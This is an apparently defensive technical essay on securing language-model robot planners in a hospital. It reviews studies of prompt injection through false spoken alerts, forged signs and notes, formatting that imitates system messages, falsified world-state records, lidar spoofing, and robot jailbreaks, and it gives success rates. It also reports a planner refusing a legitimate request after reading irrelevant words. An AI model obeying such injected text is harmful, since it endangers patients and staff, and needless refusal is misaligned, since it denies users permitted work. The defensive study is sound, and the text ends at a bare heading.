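A robot can correctly identify a nurse who gives an order, then lose that information when the order is transcribed. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a pipeline in which software transcribes a spoken command, sends the text to ChatGPT and turns the reply into ROS 2 commands. The transcript doesn't preserve the speaker's voice, so ChatGPT can't use it to identify who gave the command.

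A planner that receives speech only as text cannot check whose voice it was, so it cannot follow a prompt rule to act only on registered voices. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested such a rule on a simulated home robot with four vision-language models as planners. Steinberg and Gal inserted short false safety alerts into the audio transcript and counted how often the planner chose to stop. With the five most effective alerts, the average stop rate was 67.6% without the rule and 57.8% with it, but the rate for Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 84% to 94%.

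Labels from an earlier voice check clearly helped only one of the four models. When software marked the operator's words as verified and the alerts as coming from an unknown speaker, InternVL3.5's stop rate across all alerts fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, but GPT-5-Nano's barely changed and the other two models' rates rose slightly. A program outside the planner therefore has to enforce the labels.

The planner also cannot yet reliably verify speakers by processing the audio itself. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, found that language models that accept audio verified speakers poorly without extra training and still did worse than conventional verifiers after it. According to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), such models mainly pick up coarse characteristics of a speaker.

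A robot can also lose track of who sent a typed order. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, note that the chat interfaces they tested had one "user" role, so messages from several people had to share it. A task queue can cause the same problem. Suppose a nurse orders a medicine delivery to the second floor, a porter asks for linen to go there, and the queue combines the two into one trip under the nurse's name. The porter's request now has the nurse's permissions, and the robot might open the medicine drawer for him. The queue should keep a record of who requested each step of a combined trip.

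Losing track of who gave an order also matters after something goes wrong. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on shared assistants, links incomplete ownership records to uncertainty over who is accountable for an action.

### Roles and conflicting orders

Once the robot knows who is speaking, it should get that person's role, current shift and ward from the hospital's staff records, never from what people say about themselves. Rank is a poor substitute for role, because a surgeon may be senior to the nurse without having the authority to redirect her delivery. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that authority in offices should follow from explicit rules on ownership and delegation.

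Their experiments also show why the planner should not settle disputes. They gave 26 language models simulated office requests from people with different levels of authority. Most models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86% to 62%, while GLM-5.3 lost only three points. In a separate test, simulated users tried to obtain confidential information, sometimes by falsely claiming authorisation. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting it dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so an impostor may be more likely to succeed by persisting. These were text tasks without a robot, but a robot's planner uses the same kind of model.

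The planner can still explain a decision made by ordinary software. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes a case where one person asks for scissors but another picks up the only pair first. The robot has to say who else is affected and propose a compromise, a turn order or a refusal. Homes rarely have written rules for such conflicts, although *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) suggests that a robot with several users will need some hierarchy of control or ownership.

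### Bystanders

Most people a hospital robot meets have no role in its task. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that devices should refer proposed changes in their duties back to their users. It also raises the concern that people whom a device has not been assigned to follow could redirect it without authorisation. The same concern applies to wishes that a robot infers from someone's gaze.

But the robot can't ignore all bystanders, because one of them may be warning it about a child behind the trolley. Steinberg and Gal found no prompt that separated such warnings from false alerts. Telling the planner to distrust all audio cut the average stop rate to 11.7%, but all four models then kept less than 7% of their response to genuine hazards. Several false alerts also caused more stops than one. Gemini-3-Flash stopped in 74.2% of trials after a single alert, in 80.0% after the same alert played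 three times, and in 98.3% after three different alerts. Steinberg and Gal suspect that the model treated the different alerts as independent evidence, although one hidden loudspeaker could have played them all.

The tests covered only the planner's decisions, without a physical robot. Even so, it seems wise to move the decision from the planner to a small separate program, which could pause the robot briefly after any spoken warning, check the range sensors and then let it continue.

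### Asking again before a dangerous action

Step-up confirmation means asking for stronger evidence when an action could do more harm. A voice match might be enough to make the robot wait, while opening the drawer of controlled drugs would require a fresh approval on the nurse's phone.

The robot should send its confirmation request to a device registered to the person with authority, regardless of who is speaking. If it just asks "are you sure?" aloud, an impostor will say yes. The request should show the exact action, and the approval should cover that action once. The hospital also has to keep such requests rare, or staff will start approving them without reading them.

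### A visitor and a nurse disagree

Suppose the robot is taking medicine to Station 101 under a nurse's signed order. The nurse meets it in the corridor and tells it to go to Station 103 instead. At the same moment, a visitor tells it to go to room 9, where his mother is waiting for her tablets.

The audio software separates the two voices and checks each one before transcription. The sentences are short and overlap, so it finds only a weak match for the nurse and none for the visitor. The nurse's badge is in range, but it is also in range while the visitor is speaking, so it shows little more than that she is nearby.

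Both requests would change the destination. The visitor has no authority to do that, so the robot tells him to speak to the nurse and records his remark about his mother as an unverified report. The nurse has the authority, but a weak voice match is not enough evidence to redirect medicine. The robot waits and sends her phone a request that names the package, the old destination and the new one. If she approves, the phone signs a new order that replaces the first. If she doesn't answer within a minute, the robot carries on to Station 101, because her original order still stands.

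This arrangement limits the harm from mistakes in voice recognition. If the software had swapped the two voices, the nurse's phone would have asked her about room 9, and she could have declined. She could decline a request made with a cloned voice in the same way. The phone is now the weak point, because the visitor could use it himself if she left it unlocked on a trolley, so approvals for controlled drugs should also require a PIN or a second member of staff.

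### When an authorised person asks for harm

Authentication cannot show that an order is acceptable. The nurse could pass every check and still tell the robot to block a fire exit, either out of malice or because she has misjudged the situation.

The planner is trained to turn down harmful requests, but two attack studies from 2024, RoboPAIR and BadRobot, showed that developers could not safely rely on it to refuse such orders, as they had once hoped to. RoboPAIR automated the search for wordings that get a robot to behave dangerously, both in simulation and on real robots. BadRobot examined several weaknesses, including one that chatbot developers would not face. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a model may refuse in words and still produce the commands for the harmful action.

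Later work has focused on whether the robot can carry out the requests that the model accepts. Liu and colleagues point out that an attack succeeds only if the model accepts the request and both planning and execution succeed, so counting every failure to refuse as a success exaggerates the danger. POEX, a later attack, is designed to produce harmful plans that the robot has the skills to execute, and BadNAVer and PINA extend such attacks to robots that navigate by following instructions.

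A robot can't carry out a harmful order if it lacks the skill, but this is a weak safeguard because each new skill makes more harmful orders feasible. The robot needs a check on the action that applies regardless of who gave the order. Authentication still limits who can give harmful orders through the task channel, and it lets the hospital trace an order to an account afterwards.

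## Signs, labels and other text in the surroundings

A printed sign has no login, badge or voice that a robot could use to check who posted it. Anyone can put one up in a hospital corridor, and a camera reads a visitor's notice as accurately as one from the buildings department. A department's name on the sign is weak evidence, because a forger can print that too.

The hospital can't tell the robot to ignore all signs, because staff put up real ones that it should obey. A wet-floor board or a notice on an isolation room may warn of something the nurse did not know when she gave her order. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this difficulty trust boundary confusion. They illustrate it with three road scenes in which a car encounters the same instruction to turn right. In the first, the turn takes the car around a roadblock. In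 the second, the instruction is on a parking sign unrelated to the journey. In the third, an attacker has put the instruction where a right turn leads off a cliff.

A robot can therefore make two opposite mistakes. Chang and colleagues say it "fails open" if it follows text it should have ignored, and "fails closed" if it follows the user's order and ignores a genuine warning. The second term can mislead, because a robot that fails closed in this sense may keep moving towards the hazard.

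They define helpful and misleading text by its consequences. Let $I_u$ be the user's instruction, $I_v$ the text in the scene, $A$ the resulting plan and $C_{\text{safe}}$ the safety constraints. Then

$$\text{helpful: } A(I_u, I_v) \models C_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{misleading: } A(I_u, I_v) \not\models I_u \ \text{ or } \ A(I_u, I_v) \not\models C_{\text{safe}}$$

These definitions overlap. If the user said to drive straight on, a sign that takes the car safely around a roadblock counts as both helpful and misleading. The definitions also depend on what happens after the robot obeys, which is adequate for scoring an experiment, but a robot needs a rule it can apply before it moves.

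### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied an attacker who can show a sign to a vehicle's camera but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker knows the standing instructions of the model the vehicle uses and can query that model in advance. An automated search chose each sign's wording and colours so that it would work from many viewpoints. The models used as planners were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model.

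There were three tasks. A drone had to make an emergency landing on the emptier of two roofs, and the attacker's sign was on the crowded one. DriveLM, a driving system, had to choose an action from street photographs, and the sign pushed it towards a different, often dangerous action. CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to look for a police car, and the sign labelled an ordinary car as one. The table gives the share of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, counting only images not used in the search.

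| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.00% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| Driving | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Aerial tracking | 0.00% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |

The columns without a sign show how often each model gives the attacker's answer without being attacked. InternVL did so in a third of the driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points there.

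Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a simulator. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when the sign was present. They don't report the number of runs.

In their real-world test, Burbano and colleagues placed a small robotic car directly behind another vehicle, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 87.76% of cases when a printed sign was on the vehicle in front, 92.50% when the sign was off to the side, and 4.28% when there was no sign. InternVL's rates were 54.29%, 42.14% and 17.40%, respectively. The researchers scored the models' commands on photographs from the car's camera and did not count collisions, so these are planning-level results.

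In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to think the way was safe. The planner already had the information it needed to stop, so a better camera would not have helped.

The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance, but both contributed. In the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 6.30% of cases with optimised colours but poorly chosen words, 25.50% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.75% with both well-chosen words and optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could pick a language that few passers-by can read. An attacker with a portable screen could delete the message afterwards. The hospital's robot should therefore save an image of any text that influences a decision, because otherwise nobody may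 be able to explain later why it changed course.

### Notes that redirect a robot arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to put fruit in a blue basket. They tested 20 attack notes and a neutral one with three planners, three table layouts and three versions of the operator's command. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The planners saw photographs of a real workspace, but the arm did not move.

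GPT-4o chose the attacker's item and basket in 27.0% of attack trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The neutral note never had this effect.

Notes that looked like ordinary workspace labels never succeeded. Notes worded as messages from the control system, the operator or a safety procedure succeeded in 56.7% to 80.0% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, and in 6.0% to 13.3% with Qwen. So the wording that most influenced GPT-4o and Gemini was a claim of authority, which any forger can easily add.

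More detailed orders did not protect the planners either. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule always failed when the command only named the basket. When the command spelled out where to put fruit, vegetables and everything else, the same notes succeeded in 38.0% of trials with Gemini, 20.0% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

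The planners' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. In most failed attacks on Qwen, the explanation didn't mention the note, and Samarakoon and colleagues infer that Qwen was paying less attention to text in the scene. They also write that Qwen complied every time it mentioned the note, but by their own count it mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks. Their warning that a more conspicuous note might work better on Qwen still seems sensible.

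Some of the most effective notes said the blue basket was out of use. A careful worker would also have avoided the basket if a colleague had really written that. In one example, the planner, GPT-4o, made the mistake of sending the fruit to a different basket when it could have stopped and asked the operator.

### Text that starts a task or prevents one

A robot may also read a sign when no user has given it a task. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested this with six models in a simulated home. They overlaid the camera images with instructions to do something harmful, such as destroy an object or injure someone. On a set of 3,957 harmful instructions, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with Qwen3-VL-Plus, 59% with GPT-4o and 21% with Claude 3.5, the most resistant of the six. GPT-4o was also the automatic judge of whether an attack had succeeded.

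When Li and colleagues gave a model harmful instructions directly, 29% of them succeeded, compared with 57% when the same instructions appeared unmodified as text in the scene. One possible reason is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests from users, and this training carries over poorly to text in the surroundings.

A second attack was designed to make the robot abandon ordinary household tasks. Qwen3-VL's rate of successful plans fell from 60% to 14%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 13%. Li and colleagues report the relative drop for GPT-4o as 56.60%, but the drop calculated from their own figures is about 75%. DeepSeek-VL2's rate fell only from 12% to 10%, but it was already so low that the small drop is weak evidence of resistance.

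All of these experiments include GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current planners. A hospital would need to repeat the tests on the model it plans to use.

### The robot arm and the wet paint

Most attack studies treat any influence from a sign as a failure. Chang and colleagues measured both how often models follow misleading text and how often they ignore helpful text. They tested seven models as an image-editing assistant (250 test cases) and as a household manipulation planner (100 test cases). They overlaid helpful or misleading text in a corner of each image, then checked whether the model's plan was closer to the user's request or to the text. The rates are better for comparing models than for predicting what a robot will do, because the score counts partial resemblance and a caption in the corner of an image is a poor imitation of a sign on a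 wall.

Most of the models detected more than 80% of the overlaid messages when asked to read them, but often left the messages out of their plans. GPT-5 followed 0.0% of the misleading messages but only 3.7% of the helpful ones, so its attack rate alone would not show that it disregarded nearly every genuine warning. GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading messages and 65.0% of the helpful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 5.5% and 45.3%, respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed more misleading messages (11.5%) than helpful ones (9.3%).

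Chang and colleagues don't say which task these scores come from, though some of the GPT-4o figures in the same table match their image-editing results. They also conclude that most models were easier to mislead than to help. These scores show this only for Claude, so the conclusion is presumably based on the household task, where they found the models most vulnerable.

In the next test, a GPT-4o planner controlled a real JetCobot robot arm. A user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten notice saying that the paint was still wet and nobody should touch it. The planner ordered the move anyway. In another scene, an artwork near the arm included a phrase about stopping and looking around. The planner raised a safety alert and refused a legitimate request.

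The same system thus ignored a real warning and obeyed irrelevant words, and neither mistake depended on a convincing forgery. Each case is a single demonstration, and Chang and colleagues report no repeated trials on the arm, so the cases show that both errors can occur on real hardware but not how often.

The defence uses three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second takes this list, the user's instruction and examples of the safety norms for that setting, and classifies the text as helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan. If the text is classified as misleading, the third call must disregard it and follow the user's instruction. If the text is classified as helpful, the system hides the user's instruction from the third call, which plans from the text alone.

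With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97.0% of helpful messages and still no misleading ones. Claude's rates changed to 98.0% for helpful messages and 3.3% for misleading ones. DeepSeek-VL-7B, a small open model, improved less and followed only 38.0% of helpful messages. On average across both tasks, misleading text succeeded in 2.46% of cases. On the robot arm, the defended system warned the user about the paint and kept working beside the artwork.

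The first two calls depend on each other. When Chang and colleagues used only the listing step, six of the seven models became easier to mislead, and the rate at which Gemini was misled rose from 5.5% to 36.0%. They say this step moderately suppresses misleading behaviour, but their results are consistent with this only for GPT-4o. When they used only the judging step, Gemini's rate for helpful text fell from 45.3% to 0.1%.

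The defence has several limits. It makes three model calls in a row, which take longer than one, and the delay matters for a moving vehicle. The listing step copies words from the scene into another language model's input, where some injected text can still influence the system. The defence also performed much worse against invisible changes to the image itself, which the next section covers along with altered sensor signals. Chang and colleagues expect that authoritative wording could also get past the judging step, and such wording worked best in the tabletop experiments.

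The "helpful" verdict is the most worrying part for a hospital, because the system then hides the user's instruction and bases the entire plan on the sign. That does no harm when the sign is about wet paint and the right response is an alert, but a forged notice that got past the judge would have as much authority over the delivery as the nurse. It would be safer to keep the judging step and limit what its verdict can do. If a sign were judged helpful, the robot could pause the delivery or ask the nurse a question, while her order remained in force.

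### Hiding or filtering the text

The simplest remedy is to cover all text in the image before it reaches the planner. Samarakoon and colleagues did this with text-detection software, and none of 5,400 attack trials succeeded. Their sorting task suited this method unusually well because it required no reading. A hospital robot has to read ward numbers and medicine labels, and masking would also hide the wet-paint notice. One compromise is a restricted reader, which passes on only the text a task needs, such as a room number (see the section on planner design).

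Samarakoon and colleagues also tried a standing instruction to ignore text in the scene. It cut the attack rate to 0.3% for Gemini and 0.0% for Qwen, but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o, which still followed two of the notes in every trial where the command included the full sorting rule. With a second call that checked the plan against the original order, the rates were 4.1% for GPT-4o, 2.9% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. This check seems the better choice for a hospital because it does not require the robot to ignore every sign. But a check that only compares the plan with the order could reverse a sensible response to a genuine warning.

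Another option is a classifier that looks for malicious text. In the image-editing tests by Chang and colleagues, a filter that flagged embedded instructions and warnings blocked all the messages, both misleading and helpful. In tests by Li and colleagues, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard lowered their attack's success rate only from 75% to 52%. With another defence, SAP, the rate was 65%.

A better classifier would not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that a sentence can be harmless and still have no authority to override the user's goal. The notice about Station 101 is one example.

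### Signed and registered signs

The hospital could try to authenticate its own signs. Each one could carry a machine-readable code with a digital signature, which the robot would check against the hospital's public key.

A valid signature would not show that a sign was in the right place. Someone could move a genuine "no entry" sign to another corridor, or photograph its code and print copies. The signed data would therefore need to include the sign's location and an expiry date, and the robot would have to compare that location with its own position. The printed words must also match the signed data, but a forger could paste a real code under a false message, so the robot should act only on the signed data and treat the printed words as unverified.

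Alternatively, the hospital could keep a register of its signs and their positions. Unlike signatures, a register lets the robot notice when a sign is missing. If an attacker takes down the notice outside an isolation room, the register still lists the restriction.

But a robot with a complete register would hardly need to read signs, since it could look up the restriction. Reading is most valuable for hazards that nobody has registered yet, such as a spill or fresh paint. Whoever finds one will probably write the warning by hand in a hurry. A robot that trusted only signed or registered signs would ignore the handwritten notice beside the toy rabbit.

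Burbano and colleagues object more broadly that authentication assumes a closed, well-defined group of trusted people, such as the members of a household, and that no such group exists on a public street or in a disaster zone. They mention self-driving cars that struggle with road workers holding up signs. A hospital falls somewhere in between. It can authenticate its permanent signs, but cleaners, contractors and visitors will have good reasons to put up temporary ones.

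Burbano, Chang, Samarakoon and their colleagues did not test signed or registered signs, so the argument for them relies on how signatures and registers work in general. Such signs seem useful for permanent restrictions, but they don't seem to justify having a robot ignore all other text.

### Checking the claim, or asking someone

The robot can often check whether a sign is accurate without knowing who wrote it. Range sensors can confirm that a corridor is closed, as in the earlier example, and the building plan or staff directory may confirm that a ward has moved. In a drone example by Chang and colleagues, a sign marked a roof as a safe landing site, but the defended system detected people there and chose another site.

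Leaving the planner to weigh signs against sensor data is risky. In the robotic car test, GPT-4o's explanation included both the obstacle and the sign, but the model gave the sign more weight. A separate program should make the comparison where it can, with a fixed rule that no sign can override the sensors' detection of an obstacle.

The robot can't check some claims on signs with its sensors and maps. A camera may not be able to tell wet paint from dry, and a range sensor can't detect that a patient is infectious. In these cases, the robot can send a photograph of the sign to someone who would know. For a closed corridor or wet paint, that is probably the buildings department, since the nurse may not know either.

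An attacker can put up signs that flood staff with questions, since people answer more slowly than software. The robot should therefore remember each answer for that sign in that place until it expires, and ask again sooner only if the wording or the situation changes. A good forgery can also fool a person, so the robot should send the photograph to someone who can check whether the hospital put up the sign and doesn't have to judge it by its appearance.

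### Who may stop the robot

All these checks take time, and the robot has to do something while it waits. Stopping for every warning protects people from real hazards, but it also lets anyone who can write a fake warning disable the robot. In a semantic denial-of-service attack, the attacker stops a robot with a message that makes stopping seem right, without jamming its network or damaging its sensors. Li and colleagues used text in the scene for such an attack, and Steinberg and Gal used false spoken alerts.

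It helps if text in the scene can make a robot more cautious but can never give it permission to do something. That rule would block both Burbano and colleagues' landing sign, which labelled an unsafe roof safe, and the sign that encouraged the robotic car to drive on. It would also prevent a sign from changing the robot's destination or starting a task. A note saying the blue basket was out of use could make the arm pause and ask, but could not make it put the fruit in the red basket.

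This rule has a drawback, because some real signs give permission or directions, such as a notice that a closed corridor has reopened. The robot would need confirmation from the map or staff before using the corridor. That seems acceptable in a hospital, where a longer route usually adds a few minutes. It would be harder to accept for a car that depends on a road worker's sign to get past a building site.

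Under this rule, a false sign can still cause delay. How much delay the robot should accept depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is genuine, $H$ the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of stopping. The robot should stop if

$$pH > C$$

A twenty-second pause does very little harm, so even a doubtful warning can justify one. Stopping for an hour with someone's medicine on board is much more harmful and needs better evidence. That is why the hospital's table lets the robot stop for a corridor sign only while it asks the nurse.

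An attacker can change the values in this calculation. Once people know that the robot pauses for signs, more of the signs it meets may be fake, which lowers $p$. Short pauses for ten signs along one corridor also add up to a long delay, so the hospital should calculate $C$ for a whole delivery. As with repeated spoken alerts, more signs shouldn't automatically count as more evidence, since one person can print all ten. A sensible limit would be one short pause for each place, however many unverified signs hang there. If a robot also reported each sign to the rest of the fleet, one piece of paper could hold up every delivery. The section on messages between robots covers this problem.

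The robot also needs a default action in case nobody answers its question. For an unverified warning in an ordinary corridor, it could continue slowly, with its range sensors still able to stop it. For a notice on the door of an isolation room, it should stay out, because a mistake could spread an infection and the medicine can go to the ward desk instead. The hospital should set these defaults by place and type of hazard, so that the planner does not have to generate one during a task.

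The way a robot stops must also be safe for that particular machine. A delivery robot that halts in a fire doorway becomes a hazard, and a drone can't hover forever. A robot that pauses should go into a safe state, such as waiting at the side of the corridor, unless something is immediately in its way.

A robot should be designed to give people standing next to it more authority to stop it than it gives a sign. A visitor who sees a child behind the wheels needs a physical stop button that works immediately, without a login or the planner's involvement. A malicious visitor can press it too, but only in person and on one robot at a time, whereas a poster can hang unattended for days and affect every robot that passes.

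Restarting the robot needs its own rules. After someone presses the button, staff should check the area before the robot moves again, because whoever pressed it may have seen something the sensors missed. This check means that pressing the button can disable the robot for longer, so the hospital should log each press and send someone promptly. A pause caused by a sign should end automatically once the robot has finished its checks and applied the default for that place. If staff had to restart the robot after every sign, an attacker could keep it out of service for a whole night shift with a few sheets of paper.

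## False facts about the scene

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's robot to fetch patient A's tablets from the pharmacy shelf, but the world state lists patient B's box as patient A's. The planner follows the order, and the robot brings the wrong medicine. A filter for suspicious commands would find nothing because the order is genuine, and a program that compared the plan with the order would find no conflict.

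For this reason, Liu and colleagues distinguish the integrity of facts from the integrity of instructions in their survey. They also point out that researchers use the world state to judge whether an action is safe more often than they study how someone could corrupt that state.

### How measurements become statements

Several programs produce a line in the world state such as "patient A's box, slot 4, graspable". One finds the box in the camera image and names it. Another combines the image with depth readings to calculate where the box is relative to the camera. Sensors in the arm measure the angle of each joint, and the software uses these angles to calculate where the gripper is and whether it can reach the box. If it can, and the box fits the gripper, the software marks the box as graspable. After the robot tries to grasp the box, the software translates the gap between the gripper's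 fingers into feedback such as "grasp succeeded".

The finished line does not record any of these steps. If the camera's calibration file is wrong, or someone has tampered with the program that names objects, the line the planner receives looks the same as any other.

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, describes a simulated ROS 2 robot whose planner gets no evidence of which program published its distance readings. One program sorts 360 readings from the robot's lidar, a laser scanner, into eight directions and describes the shortest distance in each as clear or close. A second program puts these descriptions into the system prompt, a privileged part of the planner's input that also holds the developers' standing instructions.

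### An attack that only changes facts

The attack study by Liu and colleagues, which earlier sections used to explain the two success rates, tests what happens when such lines are false. They call the attack Environment State-Text Injection. The attacker has a fixed goal $G_a$, such as getting the robot to pick up a different object, and may change only a limited set of records $I$ in the world state $S$:

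$$I \subseteq W(S) \cap \text{Rel}(G_a, S)$$

Here $W(S)$ contains the records that the world state can express, and $\text{Rel}(G_a, S)$ contains those that directly concern the objects, relations, actions or task stages in the attacker's goal. The false records must keep the usual format and may mention only objects that exist and actions the robot supports. If the attacker changes several records, the false versions must support the same goal and not contradict each other. The attacker cannot change the user's order, the system prompt, the model, the skills or the physical scene, and cannot adjust the goal after seeing the plan.

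Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker already has this access, perhaps by deceiving a camera or corrupting a cache. Their success rates therefore measure how often attacks succeed once the world state is false, not how likely the world state is to be falsified.

Besides ProgPrompt, they used two other simulated environments. VoxPoser moves objects with a robot arm in continuous space, and AI2-THOR simulates rooms with objects that a robot can handle. In their examples, the false facts led the robot to take a cup when the user had asked for a book, to move the wrong block, and to pick up a tomato instead of bread. The table gives the attack's success rates, again only for tasks that the robot completed without interference.

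| Planner | Environment | Planning level | Execution level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 100.00% | 47.06% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 97.37% | 42.11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 100.00% | 48.08% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 98.18% | 63.64% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 91.38% | 41.38% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 47.62% | 34.29% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 91.11% | 44.44% |
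| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 100.00% | 48.39% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 100.00% | 50.49% |

Liu and colleagues compared these results with five other attacks. One wrote the same goal into the world state as a command, another (EIRAD) added an adversarial suffix, and three were versions of BadRobot. With DeepSeek, false facts averaged 99.12% at the planning level and 45.75% at the execution level. The command, which was the strongest of the five other attacks, averaged 80.49% and 34.62%.

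The improvements of "up to 89.32% and 43.69%" in the paper's summary are in percentage points, and both come from Qwen on AI2-THOR, where the best competing rates were 10.68% and 6.80%. With DeepSeek on VoxPoser, false facts beat the best competitor by only 5.26 points at the planning level and 2.64 at the execution level. The reported percentages are consistent with 150 trials per environment and with DeepSeek completing 38 of them on VoxPoser without interference. If those counts are right, the 2.64-point lead is a difference of one trial.

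The false facts worked best when they looked like ordinary entries. In a further test, the full attack had rates of 100.00% and 48.08%. These rates fell to 12.50% and 6.73% when the false information was in the wrong kind of field, and to 37.50% and 25.00% when the altered records did not have to be consistent. Contradictions therefore seem to protect the planner somewhat, but an attacker who controls the program that writes the records can easily keep them consistent.

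### Why many altered plans fail

More than half of the altered plans failed in most of these tests. The plans often contained the unsupported actions and unmet preconditions already described. Impossible goals can't have caused the failures, because Liu and colleagues had already removed any goal that needed a missing object or an unsupported action.

A more capable planner may remove some of this accidental protection. On AI2-THOR, GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal less than half as often as DeepSeek, but its execution-level rate was 72.01% of its planning-level rate, compared with 48.08% for DeepSeek. On VoxPoser, the two models' ratios were similar, at 45.28% and 43.25%.

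The kind of false fact probably matters too. If the world state lists a box on an empty shelf, the failure is obvious because the gripper closes on air, but if it gives the wrong patient's name for a real box, the robot can deliver the box to the wrong patient without any error in execution. A hospital should worry more about false identities than the average execution-level rate suggests.

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot, which had orders to follow a route once and return to its starting point. Given a false world state, it left the route midway and walked towards a computer. The robot did not send camera images to the planner, so the researchers wrote the description of the scene by hand. They report no success rate. The trial shows that a false description can move a real robot, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could get that description past the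 robot's own sensors.

### Three ways into a ROS 2 robot

In Dorzhiev's attack on the lidar description, the attacker publishes false distance readings on the robot's internal network, and the robot's own software turns them into text for the planner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Dorzhiev tried three patterns, with 30 runs each. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn left. False obstacles on all sides made it stop, and so did false obstacles on every side except the front, although the way ahead was clear. All 90 runs had the result the attacker wanted.

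Dorzhiev correctly concludes that the planner does not check sensor data for consistency, but the planner had only the eight labels and no second sensor to compare them with. Stopping was a reasonable response to a report of obstacles on nearly every side, so the check belongs in the software that produces the labels.

The test also had no live lidar feed, so the false readings never competed with real ones. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker who can publish lidar readings on this unprotected network can also publish commands to the wheels. False readings are therefore mainly useful for hiding the attack, because the logs will show a robot that stopped for an obstacle.

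The other two channels in *RIPA* carry false instructions. For the text channel, Dorzhiev tested three injected instructions on five models, with 100 runs for each combination. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Gemma 3n always obeyed. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B always resisted a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, but always obeyed the two that imitated the formatting of system messages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed the three instructions in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. In 15% of runs with the third instruction, it took too long to answer, which counted as a failed attack. In a separate test, text-recognition software correctly read all the injected instructions from computer-generated images.

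Dorzhiev tested the audio channel with synthetic speech and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running each of three attacks 30 times. Two attacks succeeded in every run. The planner followed the third attack's instruction in 29 runs, even though speech recognition had badly garbled it.

A filter that combined keyword rules with a second language model blocked the known text attacks but let through 58 of 570 disguised ones. It never inspected the lidar description, which went straight into the system prompt. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

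### Deceiving the sensor from outside

An attacker who can't reach the robot's network may still be able to deceive its sensors. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker can send fake pulses to make a nonexistent object appear, or suppress the reflections from a real one. According to *MOBA* (2025), such spoofing requires precisely synchronised equipment and a line of sight to the sensor. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, reports that early spoofing devices could inject 100 to 200 false points into a scan, while a recent one can inject up to 4,200 in any shape.

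A mirror can give a robot false information about the scene without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes mirrors that redirect a car's lidar beams to hide real objects or create plausible false ones. Hospitals have many shiny surfaces, so a robot there may have this problem even without an attacker.

Whether a false reading affects the plan depends on how the software combines sensors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how spoofed lidar can lead to a missed object, then a planning error and a collision. One condition is that the lidar dominates the other sensors. If the software gives the camera equal weight, the attacker may have to deceive the camera too.

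In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several VLAs are also significantly vulnerable to physical sensor attacks, with large differences between tasks and model designs. Training the models on examples of these attacks made them less vulnerable, but a hospital would still need a way to notice false readings when they occur.

### What a signature on a sensor message can prove

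Signed sensor messages would have stopped the lidar attack in *RIPA*, because the attacker's program could not have signed as the lidar. The section on middleware covers how to set this up. Signatures don't help against lasers and mirrors, which corrupt the lidar's readings before it signs them.

If a program reads signed distances and writes unsigned labels, an attacker can change the labels. The program should sign its output too and list the inputs it used, so that other software can trace a label such as "front: close" back to a particular scan.

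### Comparing two sensors

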